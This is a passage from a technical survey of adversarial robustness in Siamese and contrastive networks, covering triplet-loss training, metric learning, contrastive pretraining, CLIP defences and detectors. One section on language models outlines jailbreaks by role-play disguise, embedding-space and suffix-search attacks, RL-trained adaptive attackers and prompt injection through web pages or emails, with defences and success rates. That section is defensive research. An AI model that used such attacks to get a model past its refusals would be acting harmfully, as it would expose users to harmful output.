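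In the last two rows of the table, attacking the positive instead of the anchor lowers accuracy against 20 starts by less than a point. Choosing the negative at random removes nearly the whole advantage, because most random negatives are already far from the anchor and contribute nothing to the loss. With a single start, the random-negative model would have looked clearly better than ordinary adversarial training, but it lost more than four points when the attacker used 20 starts, while ordinary adversarial training lost half a point.

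Harder negatives aren't always better. When Mao and colleagues chose the closest negative from 1,000 images, accuracy against one-start PGD was 51.2%. With 2,000 images it was 50.2%, and each training step took over three times as long as with a random negative. The one-point difference could easily be noise, although the FaceNet paper had reported something similar for faces.

One of the less prominent results from Mao and colleagues is more relevant to Siamese networks than their headline result. They also discarded the classifier's final layer, which turns embeddings into labels, and labelled each image by a vote among its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Accuracy under attack was 51.7% with the triplet loss and 47.5% with adversarial training alone. The learned distance itself had therefore become more robust, and the gain did not depend on the final layer.

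The new embeddings also made successful attacks easier to detect. Mao and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's embeddings and flagged images whose embeddings were unlikely for their assigned class. Compared with the other robust training methods, the triplet loss raised the detector's area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing, by up to 0.06 on CIFAR-10, 0.04 on MNIST and 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet. However, these attacks aimed only to change the label. An attacker who knew about the detector would also try to move the image's embedding near the centre of the wrong class.

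In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar method called AT²L. The anchor is again an attacked image, but the positive is its clean original and the negative comes from the class the network mistook the attacked image for. Their tests illustrate this view's central claim. Networks trained on gradient attacks such as FGSM had almost no resistance to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Training on Carlini-Wagner examples gave decent protection against both kinds of attack. A network may resist only the attacks it trained on, so it is better to train on the strongest one available.

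Mao and colleagues' results are more encouraging here. They trained only on changes limited by the max norm, but their CIFAR-10 network also did better than adversarial training against PGD limited by the L2 norm (41.1% versus 36.8%) and against JSMA, which alters a few pixels heavily (48.6% versus 40.4%).

### Networks that output a distance

All of these defences protect a classifier and use the distance only as a training aid. A face-recognition system outputs the distance itself instead of a class, and it has to work for people who were not in the training set.

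Adversarial training is more complicated with a contrastive or triplet loss than with a classifier's loss. A classifier's loss on one image depends on that image and its label, so an attacker can maximise it one image at a time. A contrastive or triplet loss also depends on the other images in the pair or triplet. If the attacker alters one of those too, the most damaging change to the first image may be different. Each image also appears in many pairs, and a change that does the most damage in one pair may do little in another.

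Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, set out three ways to pose the problem:

- **Attack the whole training set at once.** The attacker alters every image together to maximise the average loss over all pairs. This is the most direct translation of the min-max recipe, but it is far too expensive, because training normally works through small batches.
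- **Attack each pair or triplet separately.** The attacker alters one chosen member and leaves the rest clean.
- **Penalise movement.** Training uses clean pairs, with an added penalty λ·max D(x + δ, x) on the farthest that any change δ within the budget can move an image from its own original.

The movement penalty acts directly on how far an attacker can move an embedding, which the class-separation losses left uncontrolled. For their main experiments, however, Panum and colleagues attacked one member of each pair or triplet. They chose the positive because bringing negatives too close to the anchor can make training unstable. To save time, they computed each training attack with a single gradient step from a random starting point, and they tested with five steps of PGD.

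Accuracy here is recall at 1, the share of images whose nearest neighbour in the embedding space belongs to the same class. For birds, cars and products, none of the test classes appeared in training. The table gives results for the contrastive loss with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Robust training, clean | Robust training, attacked |
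|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200-2011) | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| Cars (CARS196) | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| Products from eBay (SOP) | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |
| Web pages (VisualPhish) | 78.2% | 35.7% | 76.8% | 56.7% |

The second column strongly supports at least the negative part of this view, that learning to compare does not by itself give a network useful protection. These networks had learned distances from contrastive pairs in the standard way, and a weak attack reduced their accuracy to almost nothing on three of the four datasets.

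Panum and colleagues report a 5-fold improvement on birds (3.9% to 20.3%) and a 76-fold improvement on products (0.7% to 53.6%) as the ends of their range. These ratios mostly reflect how close to zero the initial accuracy was. With the triplet loss, accuracy on products rose nearly 200-fold, from 0.2% to 39.3%, yet that network was much less accurate under attack than the one with the 76-fold gain.

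The test on web pages is the closest to a real security use. VisualPhishNet, a phishing detector, compares a suspicious page with stored screenshots of well-known sites. Its developers' tests had suggested that it was more robust, but it scored 42.8% under the attack by Panum and colleagues, whose own robustly trained network scored 56.7%.

### Attacks that make training collapse

A budget of 2.5/255 is small. Stronger attacks can make the triplets so hard that the encoder learns to map every image to nearly the same point, as Schroff and colleagues had already seen with the hardest clean triplets. Classifiers don't have this problem because their labels prevent it.

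Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, respond by limiting how hard the attack may make each triplet. They define the hardness of a triplet as

H = D(a, p) − D(a, n),

which lies between −2 and 2 when all embeddings have length one. If the anchor is 0.5 from the positive and 0.6 from the negative, H is −0.1. Their attack uses PGD on all three images to raise H but stops when it reaches a set target. A target of 2 would amount to the full inner maximisation, and a target equal to the triplet's existing hardness would amount to ordinary training.

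Zhou and Patel let the target hardness rise as training proceeds. With a margin of 0.2, the target starts at −0.2, the hardness at which a triplet only just satisfies the margin. When the loss has fallen to 0.1, the target is −0.1, and it approaches 0 as the loss does. At 0, the attacked anchor is equally far from the positive and the negative. The encoder therefore faces weak attacks while it is still learning to arrange clean images, and stronger attacks later. When they fixed the target at 0 from the start, the encoder collapsed and recall on clean bird images fell to 0.8%.

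They also add a term that keeps the attacked copy of an anchor closer to the anchor than the positive is. Logit pairing uses the same idea, that an altered image should stay nearer to its original than to other members of its class.

The full method is more robust than the previous best defence but has lower recall on clean images than ordinary training. With a budget of 8/255 and 32 attack steps during training, it scored 36.0 for birds on a robustness measure that combines ten attacks, compared with 33.9 for the earlier defence and 3.8 for ordinary training. Recall on clean bird images was 34.9%, against 27.5% for the earlier defence and 53.9% for ordinary training. Clean recall fell from 62.9% to 46.8% for products, but by only about two points for cars. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that the advantage in clean recall over the earlier defence comes largely from how they sampled triplets rather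 than from the new attack.

The combined robustness score can be misleading. The collapsed encoder, with 0.8% recall, scored 29.7, while a working version of the method, with 38.4% clean recall, scored 29.6. Some of the ten attacks count as failures if the embedding doesn't move, and no attack can move it when every image has the same embedding. Shrinking the embedding space therefore makes attacks look weak. This is the reverse of the scale problem with the class-separation losses, where stretching the space makes margins look wide.

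Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, also object to this score, on the grounds that it ignores where things stood before the attack and mixes two measures of similarity. Their replacement compares what an attack achieved with what it aimed for:

resistance = (1 − (after − before)/(goal − before)) × 100%.

If an attacker tries to lower a measure from 60 to 0 and gets it to 24, the attack has covered 60% of the way, so resistance is 40%. The attack that measured only how far an embedding moved is also dropped.

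Tian and colleagues strengthen the attack in their defence by altering fewer images at a time. Suppose the three embeddings lie on a line with the anchor in the middle, and the attacker wants to raise hardness by 0.4. If all three images can change, each embedding has to move only 0.1. If only the anchor can change, it has to move 0.2, because each step away from the positive is also a step towards the negative. If only the positive and negative can change, each has to move 0.2. The defence alternates between attacking the anchor and attacking the other two, so the encoder learns to cope with larger movements. To avoid collapse, Tian and colleagues monitor the hardness of triplets, giving more weight to images near the anchor, and stop the attack when this weighted measure reaches zero.

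Tian and colleagues raised resistance on birds to 51.6%, from 47.2% with Zhou and Patel's method, and clean recall stayed at 34.9%. On products, resistance rose from 77.7% to 81.3%, and clean recall improved slightly. They used half as many attack steps, so the triplet structure does seem to matter when choosing which images to attack. But they didn't recover the 19 points of clean recall lost to robust training on birds.

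### When there is no trusted reference

Most of these tests assume that the attacker can alter the query but not the stored images. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) looks at clustering, where a system groups unlabelled images by their distances from each other. Clustering uses no stored reference, and every image may come from the attacker, who can then alter both images in every comparison.

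Ke's defence trains three encoders together. Each leaves out a different third of the training data, which encourages the encoders to rely on different features. The training attacks target all three encoders at once, and the encoders vote at test time. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, recall at 1 on the bird images was 7.16% without a defence, 17.98% with adversarial training and 24.02% with the three encoders. Recall on clean images was around 53% in all three cases.

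The attack still badly damaged clustering itself, which Ke scores by how well the groups agree with the true classes, with 100 for perfect agreement. The score fell from 60.0 to 31.0 without a defence, and from 56.9 to 38.0 with the three encoders. Part of the improvement may be less solid than it looks, because Ke chose voting over averaging the embeddings to stop an attacker from computing gradients, which is a form of gradient masking. However, each encoder also beat the other defences on its own, so the vote can't account for the whole gain.

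Few-shot classifiers raise the same question about references. They learn a distance on many classes, then receive a handful of labelled images of a new class and label each query by the nearest class average. With five labelled images per class, an attacker who alters one of them moves the class average only a fifth as far as that image's own embedding moves. An attacker who alters the query moves its embedding the full distance, so it makes sense to attack queries first during training. The new class has too few images for adversarial training, so robustness has to carry over from other classes. Panum and colleagues' tests suggest that this can work, but unevenly. Under attack, their network kept about 80% of its clean accuracy on unseen products and only 35% on unseen birds. It had trained on roughly 11,000 products and 100 bird species, which may explain the gap, though the two sets of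 photographs differ in many other ways.

### Attacked pairs for language models

Language models face a different sort of attack called a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-play. The attacker isn't limited to small changes and may rewrite the whole prompt as long as it still makes the harmful request. Two prompts are a matching pair if a person would see the same request in both, which is close to Wang and colleagues' idea of a human distance.

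*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) follows this logic. It pairs 100 harmful requests with disguised versions and trains the model to give each disguised version the same refusal it already gives the plain one. This is much like logit pairing, but with written responses instead of logits.

*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) uses triplets. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues build on circuit breakers, a defence that changes a model's internal embeddings of harmful exchanges so that it produces nonsense instead of a harmful answer. They show that the circuit-breaker loss is a version of Hadsell and colleagues' contrastive loss that pairs an embedding from the original model with one from the retrained model. This loss moves harmful embeddings away from their old positions but doesn't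 specify where they should go.

Their triplet loss does. Let h be the original model's embedding of a harmful exchange, h′ the retrained model's embedding of it, and c the average of the retrained model's harmful embeddings in the batch. The loss for this exchange is

max(0, D(h′, c) − D(h′, h) + α),

which gathers harmful exchanges into one cluster away from their old positions. For a harmless exchange, with embeddings b and b′, the loss is

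max(0, D(b, b′) − D(b′, c) + α).

This keeps the harmless exchange near its old position and far from the harmful cluster. Another term keeps the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts close to their original values.

Plain harmful requests make poor training examples because most models already refuse them. Simko and colleagues therefore insert a small attack network between two layers of the model and train it to make the model give harmful answers. They use the embeddings it produces in the triplets and retrain it periodically as the model changes. The attack network serves the same purpose as PGD does for images.

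Simko and colleagues trained on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples and tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. In one test, the attacker could directly set the numbers that represent the prompt, without finding words that produce them. These attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 29% of the time against earlier defences of this type and 5% of the time against the new one. For REINFORCE-GCG, an attack that searches for harmful-looking or meaningless text to add to the prompt, the rate fell from 14% to 0%.

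The drop from 29% to 5% is more informative than the success rate of zero against one text attack. An attacker who controls the input numbers directly has more freedom than one who can only choose words, and circuit breakers were known to be weak against this kind of attack. Despite the zero, a search designed around the new loss might still succeed.

Some newer work builds that search into the evaluation. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against every combination of model and defence. Its own defence reduced attack success on the open-weight reasoning models tested, for both jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which hostile instructions arrive inside a web page or email that the model reads. Other work applies contrastive training to a separate detector and leaves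 the model unchanged, as in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026).

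## The view that contrastive pretraining can supply robustness without labels

Triplet loss adversarial training and related methods need labelled images to choose matching and non-matching examples and to define what counts as an error. Labels are expensive, and robust models seem to need more training images than ordinary models do. On this view, the hard part of the training can use unlabelled images, which are plentiful. The encoder first learns to match altered copies of the same image, including attacked copies, and then learns the class labels.

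### Matching an image with an altered copy of itself

Most of this work builds on SimCLR, a Siamese method from 2020. SimCLR takes a batch of unlabelled images and makes two altered views of each by cropping at random, flipping and distorting the colours. The two views of one image form a matching pair, and views of the other images in the batch serve as non-matches.

The loss is called InfoNCE. For a view a, its partner b and non-matching views n₁, n₂ and so on, it is

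L = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / ( exp(s(a, b)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(a, nᵢ)/τ) ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The temperature τ is a setting that controls how strongly the most similar non-matches count. Suppose that τ is 0.5, that a has similarity 0.8 to its partner, and that there are two non-matches with similarities 0.3 and 0.1. The three exponentials are 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22, so the partner's share of the total is 62% and the loss is 0.48. If an attack on a lowers its similarity to the partner to 0.2 and raises the first non-match to 0.6, the partner's share falls to 25% and the loss rises to 1.40.

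InfoNCE is in effect a classification loss in which every image is its own class. It doesn't teach the encoder categories such as "cat", so a second stage, fine-tuning, has to add them using labelled images. Standard linear fine-tuning freezes the encoder and trains only a single new layer on clean images. Adversarial full fine-tuning applies ordinary adversarial training to the whole network, starting from the pretrained weights. Linear fine-tuning is the better test of this view, because any robustness has to come from the pretraining.

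### Attacking an image that has no label

PGD normally raises a classifier's loss on the correct label. Without labels, it can raise the contrastive loss instead, until the encoder matches the image to a different one in the batch. Adding the attacked copy to the matching pair as a third view then trains the encoder to ignore the attack, just as it learns to ignore a change of colour.

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduced this method as RoCL. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the accuracy of plain SimCLR with a linear layer fell from 91.3% to 0.6% under PGD. RoCL scored 83.7% on clean images and 40.3% on attacked ones, close to the 81.6% and 44.5% of supervised adversarial training. Training the final layer on attacked labelled images raised RoCL's robust accuracy to 47.7%.

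Contrastive pretraining needs an effective training attack to produce robustness. RoCL reached only 9.3% when the attack simply lowered the cosine similarity between the two views.

RoCL also seemed to resist kinds of attack that it had not trained on, but its results under L2 attacks look odd. Its accuracy was 66.4% at a budget of 0.25 and 63.8% at 0.5, while the supervised network's fell from 72.3% to 59.3%. Doubling the budget should lower accuracy by more than 2.6 points, so PGD may have missed some adversarial examples. Later results with AutoAttack gave some support to this suspicion.

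### Four methods compared

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method, ACL, at about the same time. They tried attacking both views, attacking one view, and running two comparisons side by side, one between clean views and one between attacked views. The last worked best. The two comparisons share almost all their weights but have separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using averages over the batch. Clean and attacked images produce quite different averages, and mixing them lowers accuracy on both.

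ACL's most impressive results come from tests with few labels, and they are the best argument for using the approach to reduce the need for labels. Jiang and colleagues pretrained on all the CIFAR-10 training images, used the available labels to train a model that predicted the rest, and then ran adversarial training on the full set of images. With 10% of the labels, pretraining made little difference to robust accuracy (51.1%, against 50.4% without it). With 1%, it raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 50.7% and clean accuracy from 41.9% to 75.7%.

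The next method, AdvCL, addressed a loss of robustness between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that RoCL and ACL attack cropped and recoloured views, whereas a real attacker alters the full image, so they added an attacked copy of the full image as a third view. This gave 50.2% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 42.5% when they attacked the two altered views. A fourth view containing only the image's fine detail added another 0.3 points.

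AdvCL also clusters the unlabelled images and uses the cluster numbers as stand-in labels during pretraining. Without these labels, robust accuracy fell from 50.5% to 48.9%, and clean accuracy fell by three points.

DeACL separates the two jobs that the earlier methods do together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, first train an ordinary SimCLR encoder with no attacks. Its embedding of each image, z, then becomes the target for a second encoder f, which learns by minimising

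L = d(f(x), z) + 2·d(f(x′), f(x)),

where x′ is the attacked image and d is a distance based on cosine similarity. The first term keeps the clean embedding near the target, and the second keeps the attacked embedding near the clean one.

Doing contrastive learning and adversarial training one after the other also takes much less computation than doing both at once. If contrastive learning takes 10 times as many training steps as supervised learning, and attacks make each step take 7 times as long, doing both at once takes 70 times as much computation as ordinary training, while doing them in sequence takes about 17 times as much. Zhang and colleagues needed 0.45 days on one graphics processor, while AdvCL needed the equivalent of 12.6 days.

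The table compares the four methods on CIFAR-10, with the same small network (ResNet-18) and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The DeACL figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others from Fan and colleagues.

| Pretraining | Linear, clean | Linear, PGD | Linear, AutoAttack | Full, clean | Full, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 79.8% | 44.4% | 42.2% | 79.9% | 46.2% |
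| RoCL (2020) | 79.9% | 39.5% | 28.4% | 81.0% | 47.9% |
| ACL (2020) | 77.9% | 42.9% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| AdvCL (2021) | 80.9% | 50.5% | 42.6% | 83.6% | 49.8% |
| DeACL (2022) | 80.2% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 84.0% | 50.4% |

"Linear" means standard linear fine-tuning and "full" means adversarial full fine-tuning. RoCL loses 11 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, so much of its apparent robustness was probably due to a weak test. (The DeACL paper gives RoCL's AutoAttack score as 23.4%. This looks like a copying error, since the rest of the row is identical.)

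The later methods perform better, and with linear fine-tuning DeACL beats an encoder trained with labels throughout. Full fine-tuning removes most of the differences between methods. When labels and attacks are both available, even the best pretraining adds only about four points to robust accuracy.

It is less clear that the robustness comes from contrasting images. DeACL's second stage, the only one that involves attacks, uses no non-matching pairs. When Zhang and colleagues added some, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 45.3% to 34.2%. The second term of their loss is close to the movement penalty that Panum and colleagues described for learned distances, so the robustness seems to come from adversarial training in the usual way. Contrastive learning still helps by supplying good targets. Two first-stage encoders trained with non-matching pairs led to AutoAttack accuracies of 45.3% and 46.3%,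 while three trained without them led to accuracies between 41.3% and 44.1%.

### Strong alterations and later methods

Contrastive learning depends on heavy cropping and recolouring, because mild changes make the matching task too easy to teach the encoder much. According to *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023), the same alterations damage robustness. Under the mild alterations of supervised training, CIFAR-10 images of different classes always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, so changing each image by up to 8/255 cannot make them identical. Heavy cropping reduces this gap almost to zero, since a photograph of a bird and one of a cat can both yield a plain black patch. The encoder then has to separate images that an attacker could make identical.

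The DynACL method starts with strong alterations and weakens them step by step, while giving the attacked images more and more weight. An extended version, DynACL++, then runs adversarial training with cluster numbers as labels. Under AutoAttack, DynACL++ reached 46.5% accuracy, compared with 37.6% for ACL and 46.2% for supervised adversarial training. Its lead over supervised training is too small to mean much, but ACL had trailed supervised training by more than eight points. Keeping the alterations fixed at half strength gave only 41.8%.

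Some newer work aims mainly at faster training. In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) take 16 crops of each image instead of two and pull the embedding of each crop towards the average of all 16. They prevent collapse by discouraging the numbers in the embedding from duplicating each other, so they don't need non-matching pairs. They also use "free" adversarial training, which gets the attack and the weight update from the same gradient calculation. Training took 97 minutes, compared with 934 for an adversarially trained version of SimCLR. With a linear layer, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 75.9% on clean images and 33.3% under PGD at 8/255, against 72.9% and 16.8% for the SimCLR version. The accuracy under attack is still well below the 54.0% that DeACL had reported under a similar attack three years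 earlier.

Other researchers start from published, pretrained encoders. An attacker can download the same encoder and prepare images that mislead systems built on it, without knowing what those systems do. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier defence that raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but cut clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Its own defence, ZePAD, combines two public encoders, fine-tuned on attacked images, with a third encoder trained locally on clean images. It relies on whichever is more confident, on the theory that a network is most confident about inputs like those it trained on.

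With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD left clean accuracy about the same on CIFAR-10 (93.3% before and 93.6% after) and raised it from 66.4% to 94.6% on house numbers. The gain on house numbers probably has little to do with robustness, because the third encoder had trained on house numbers and the public ones had not. Lei and colleagues report gains in robust accuracy of up to 73.9 points, but the attacker in these tests works from the public encoder, not the finished system. An attacker with access to the whole system could look for a change that makes the clean-image encoder confidently wrong. ZePAD also needs labels for fine-tuning, so it only partly fits the label-free idea.

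### Whether ordinary contrastive pretraining makes a model weaker

Many published encoders were trained without attacked images. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that contrastive pretraining of this kind leaves a model easier to attack than supervised training does.

They trained the same network in three ways, with nearly identical alterations and for equally long, and averaged five runs of each. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with AutoAttack limited to a very small budget of 1/255.

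| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Contrastive without labels | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The pattern also appeared in video. One label-free model recognised actions far better than a supervised model on clean clips (75.5% versus 59.4%), but did worse under attack (4.0% versus 12.6%).

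Gupta and colleagues blame the non-matching pairs. Without labels, SimCLR treats every other image in the batch as a non-match, including images of the same class. With ten equally common classes, about one non-match in ten is from the same class, so the loss pushes images of trucks, for example, away from each other. The embeddings all have length one, so they lie on a sphere. Because the loss pushes them all apart, they spread evenly over it and leave little space between classes. The average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class for the supervised contrastive network, but only 1.19 times for the label-free one.

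Their remedy is to stop pushing away any image whose embedding is already very similar to the anchor's. The similarity threshold starts at 0.99, when the embeddings are still unreliable, and falls to 0.7 as training proceeds. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, which closes about half the gap to the supervised contrastive network. Added to RoCL and ACL, the same change raised AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 by about two points, to 43.1% and 41.3%. (The starting score for RoCL, 40.8%, is far above the 28.4% that Fan and colleagues measured. The networks differ, but that hardly seems enough to explain it.)

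The last step of this explanation is that well-separated classes resist attack, but Su and colleagues' work on neural collapse is evidence against this. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, also measured the distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found that these distances did not explain which encoders were more robust.

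They dispute the main finding too. They averaged accuracy on ImageNet over a range of attacks, some made for each image and some that apply a single change to every image. MoCoV3, a contrastive encoder, scored 40.5%, while a supervised network scored 34.5% and SimCLR 32.1%. If non-matching pairs were the main problem, MoCoV3 should not have come first. But on CIFAR-10, with a linear layer and a one-step FGSM attack, the supervised network scored 42.8%, SimCLR 37.9% and MoCoV3 33.0%.

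The ranking therefore depends on the images, the attack and the exact method. It also matters less than it might appear, because a proper attack defeats all of these encoders, so contrastive pretraining without adversarial examples in training is not a defence. In Gupta and colleagues' own ImageNet tests on ResNet-50 networks, PGD at just 1/255 reduced accuracy to 0.65% for the supervised network, 0.24% for SimCLR and 1.89% for BYOL, which uses no non-matching pairs.

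### Models that match images with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies contrastive learning to images and text. It has a separate encoder for each, so it isn't strictly a Siamese network, but both encoders produce embeddings in the same space. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions.

CLIP can then classify images into categories that nobody labelled for it, a task called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the image. If an image scores 0.30 with the dog caption and 0.25 with the cat caption, an attacker only has to overcome a gap of 0.05 to change the classification.

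CLIP is easy to fool with adversarial examples. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.00% on ten of 15 image datasets and to an average of 2.7% across all 15.

The usual defence is to fine-tune the image encoder on attacked images. Doing this with an ordinary classification loss damages the link between images and text, and with it the ability to handle new categories. As the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains, a method called TeCoA avoids this by keeping the captions in the loss. For an attacked image x′ with the correct caption t_y, its loss is

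L = −log [ exp(s(x′, t_y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(x′, tₖ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the captions of all the classes. This is InfoNCE again, with captions in place of altered views. Fine-tuned on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255, TeCoA averaged 56.1% on clean images and 38.6% on attacked ones over 15 sets of images, according to *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025).

TeCoA needs to know the right caption for each training image. FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, needs neither labels nor the text encoder. With f₀ for CLIP's original image encoder and f for the new one, it minimises

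L = max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖².

The attacker can leave an image unchanged, so a small loss guarantees that the embeddings of clean images also stay close to the originals. Systems that use CLIP's encoder, such as chatbots that answer questions about pictures, can therefore adopt the new encoder without retraining. FARE is similar to DeACL's second stage, and *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) applies DeACL's loss to large pretrained encoders in the same way.

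Papers disagree on how much robustness FARE gives up to preserve the embeddings. In the AutoAttack comparison in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, TeCoA averaged 37.6% and FARE 37.2%. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that its own method gained 23.84% in robust accuracy over FARE, with a loss of 3.41% in clean accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile unless the training or attack settings differed a lot.

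The best average in the AutoAttack comparison was 43.9%, for a new method that arranges the categories in hierarchies. The same encoder scored 86.7% on STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals, but 9.0% on a set that required telling aircraft models apart. Classes that look alike have captions with similar embeddings, so a small shift in the image's embedding is enough to cause an error.

### Defending CLIP without retraining it

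Fine-tuning lowers accuracy on clean images, so several groups have tried to leave CLIP's weights unchanged and apply a defence to each image as it arrives. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes one family of such defences, which rely on clean and attacked images responding differently to random noise. Other defences average CLIP's predictions over several altered copies of the image, or adjust the captions slightly for each image.

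*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) presents CSR, a defence that uses a frequency filter to pick out suspicious images and then corrects them. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, with attacks designed to break the match between the image and its caption, to produce a chosen wrong answer, or to disturb the embedding without using labels. TTC is an earlier defence that adds a change to the image to counter the attack.

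| Defence | Clean | Break the caption match | Chosen wrong answer | Disturb the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 48.0% | 45.9% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| TTC | 40.9% | 0.3% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| CSR | 62.5% | 60.1% | 45.0% | 47.6% |

CSR seems to offer the same protection as FARE or better, while reducing clean accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 15.9. It is also fast, taking about 4 milliseconds for a clean image and 26 for an attacked one, compared with 3.4 for CLIP alone. But its robust accuracy falls by 15 points when the attacker changes goal, while FARE's hardly changes. Because CSR is so sensitive to the attacker's goal, it may well lose more accuracy against an attack designed around its filter.

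Results for these defences also vary widely between datasets. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports 65.9% clean and 60.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet for its own method, compared with 68.1% and 0.6% for undefended CLIP. R-TPT, an older method that adjusts the captions and combines several views, did about as well, with 71.2% and 60.0%. But on attacked CIFAR-10 images, R-TPT scored 82.1% and the new method scored 53.7%. R-TPT is slow, taking about 176 milliseconds per image in the CSR comparison.

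Robustness also depends on the size of the attack budget. In the same ImageNet test, TTE, which averages over altered copies of an image, kept 32.4% accuracy under attack and was more accurate than plain CLIP on clean images. In the tests in *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), TTE again had the highest clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was below 10% at a budget of 4/255 and almost zero at 16/255.

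## The view that comparison should check another model's answer

Some defences for CLIP leave its weights unchanged and treat each image as it arrives. A detector also works on each image as it arrives, but gives no answer when something looks wrong.

The case for detectors is that every adversarial example looks like one thing but is labelled as another. Suppose an attacker slightly changes a photograph of a dog so that a classifier labels it "cat". The photograph still looks like a dog, so a second model that compares it with known cats, or with something else that the label implies, could detect the mismatch. The attacker then has to fool both models with the same small change.

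A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of unattacked inputs that it flags. A false alarm is a kind of missed match, because an unattacked image has failed to match its own label. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%.

### Comparing an image with a cleaned copy

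Some attacks, such as JSMA and one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, limit how many pixels they change but not how much they change each one. Because they can change only a few pixels, they tend to change them heavily. A pixel with colour values of 0.32, 0.56 and 0.62 might become 0.33, 0.55 and 0.96, which shows up as a bright speckle.

*Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector called AEPecker that exploits these speckles. It marks small, isolated groups of pixels with extreme colour values and fills them in from their surroundings, which is called inpainting. A Siamese network then compares the original image with the inpainted copy. Zuo and colleagues trained the network with the contrastive loss on 10,000 unattacked and 10,000 attacked images. Each unattacked image formed a matching pair with its inpainted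 copy, and each attacked image formed a non-matching pair with its copy.

On CIFAR-10, AEPecker detected 98.4% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 99.5% of the JSMA images, with a false alarm rate of 2.0%. On MNIST, it detected about 99% of each, with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. A CIFAR-10 detector trained on only one of the two attacks detected more than 98% of the images made with the other.

The quality of the cleaning hardly mattered. When Zuo and colleagues cleaned images just by reducing the number of colours, which leaves many of the speckles in place, the detection rate stayed above 99%. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector, used the same colour reduction but compared only the classifier's answers before and after the reduction. It caught 4.1% of JSMA images and 36.5% of Carlini-Wagner images.

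Zuo and colleagues credit the Siamese design for this difference. A simpler explanation is that AEPecker had trained on attacked images and the speckles are easy to see in the original. A network trained the same way on single images might do just as well without comparing anything.

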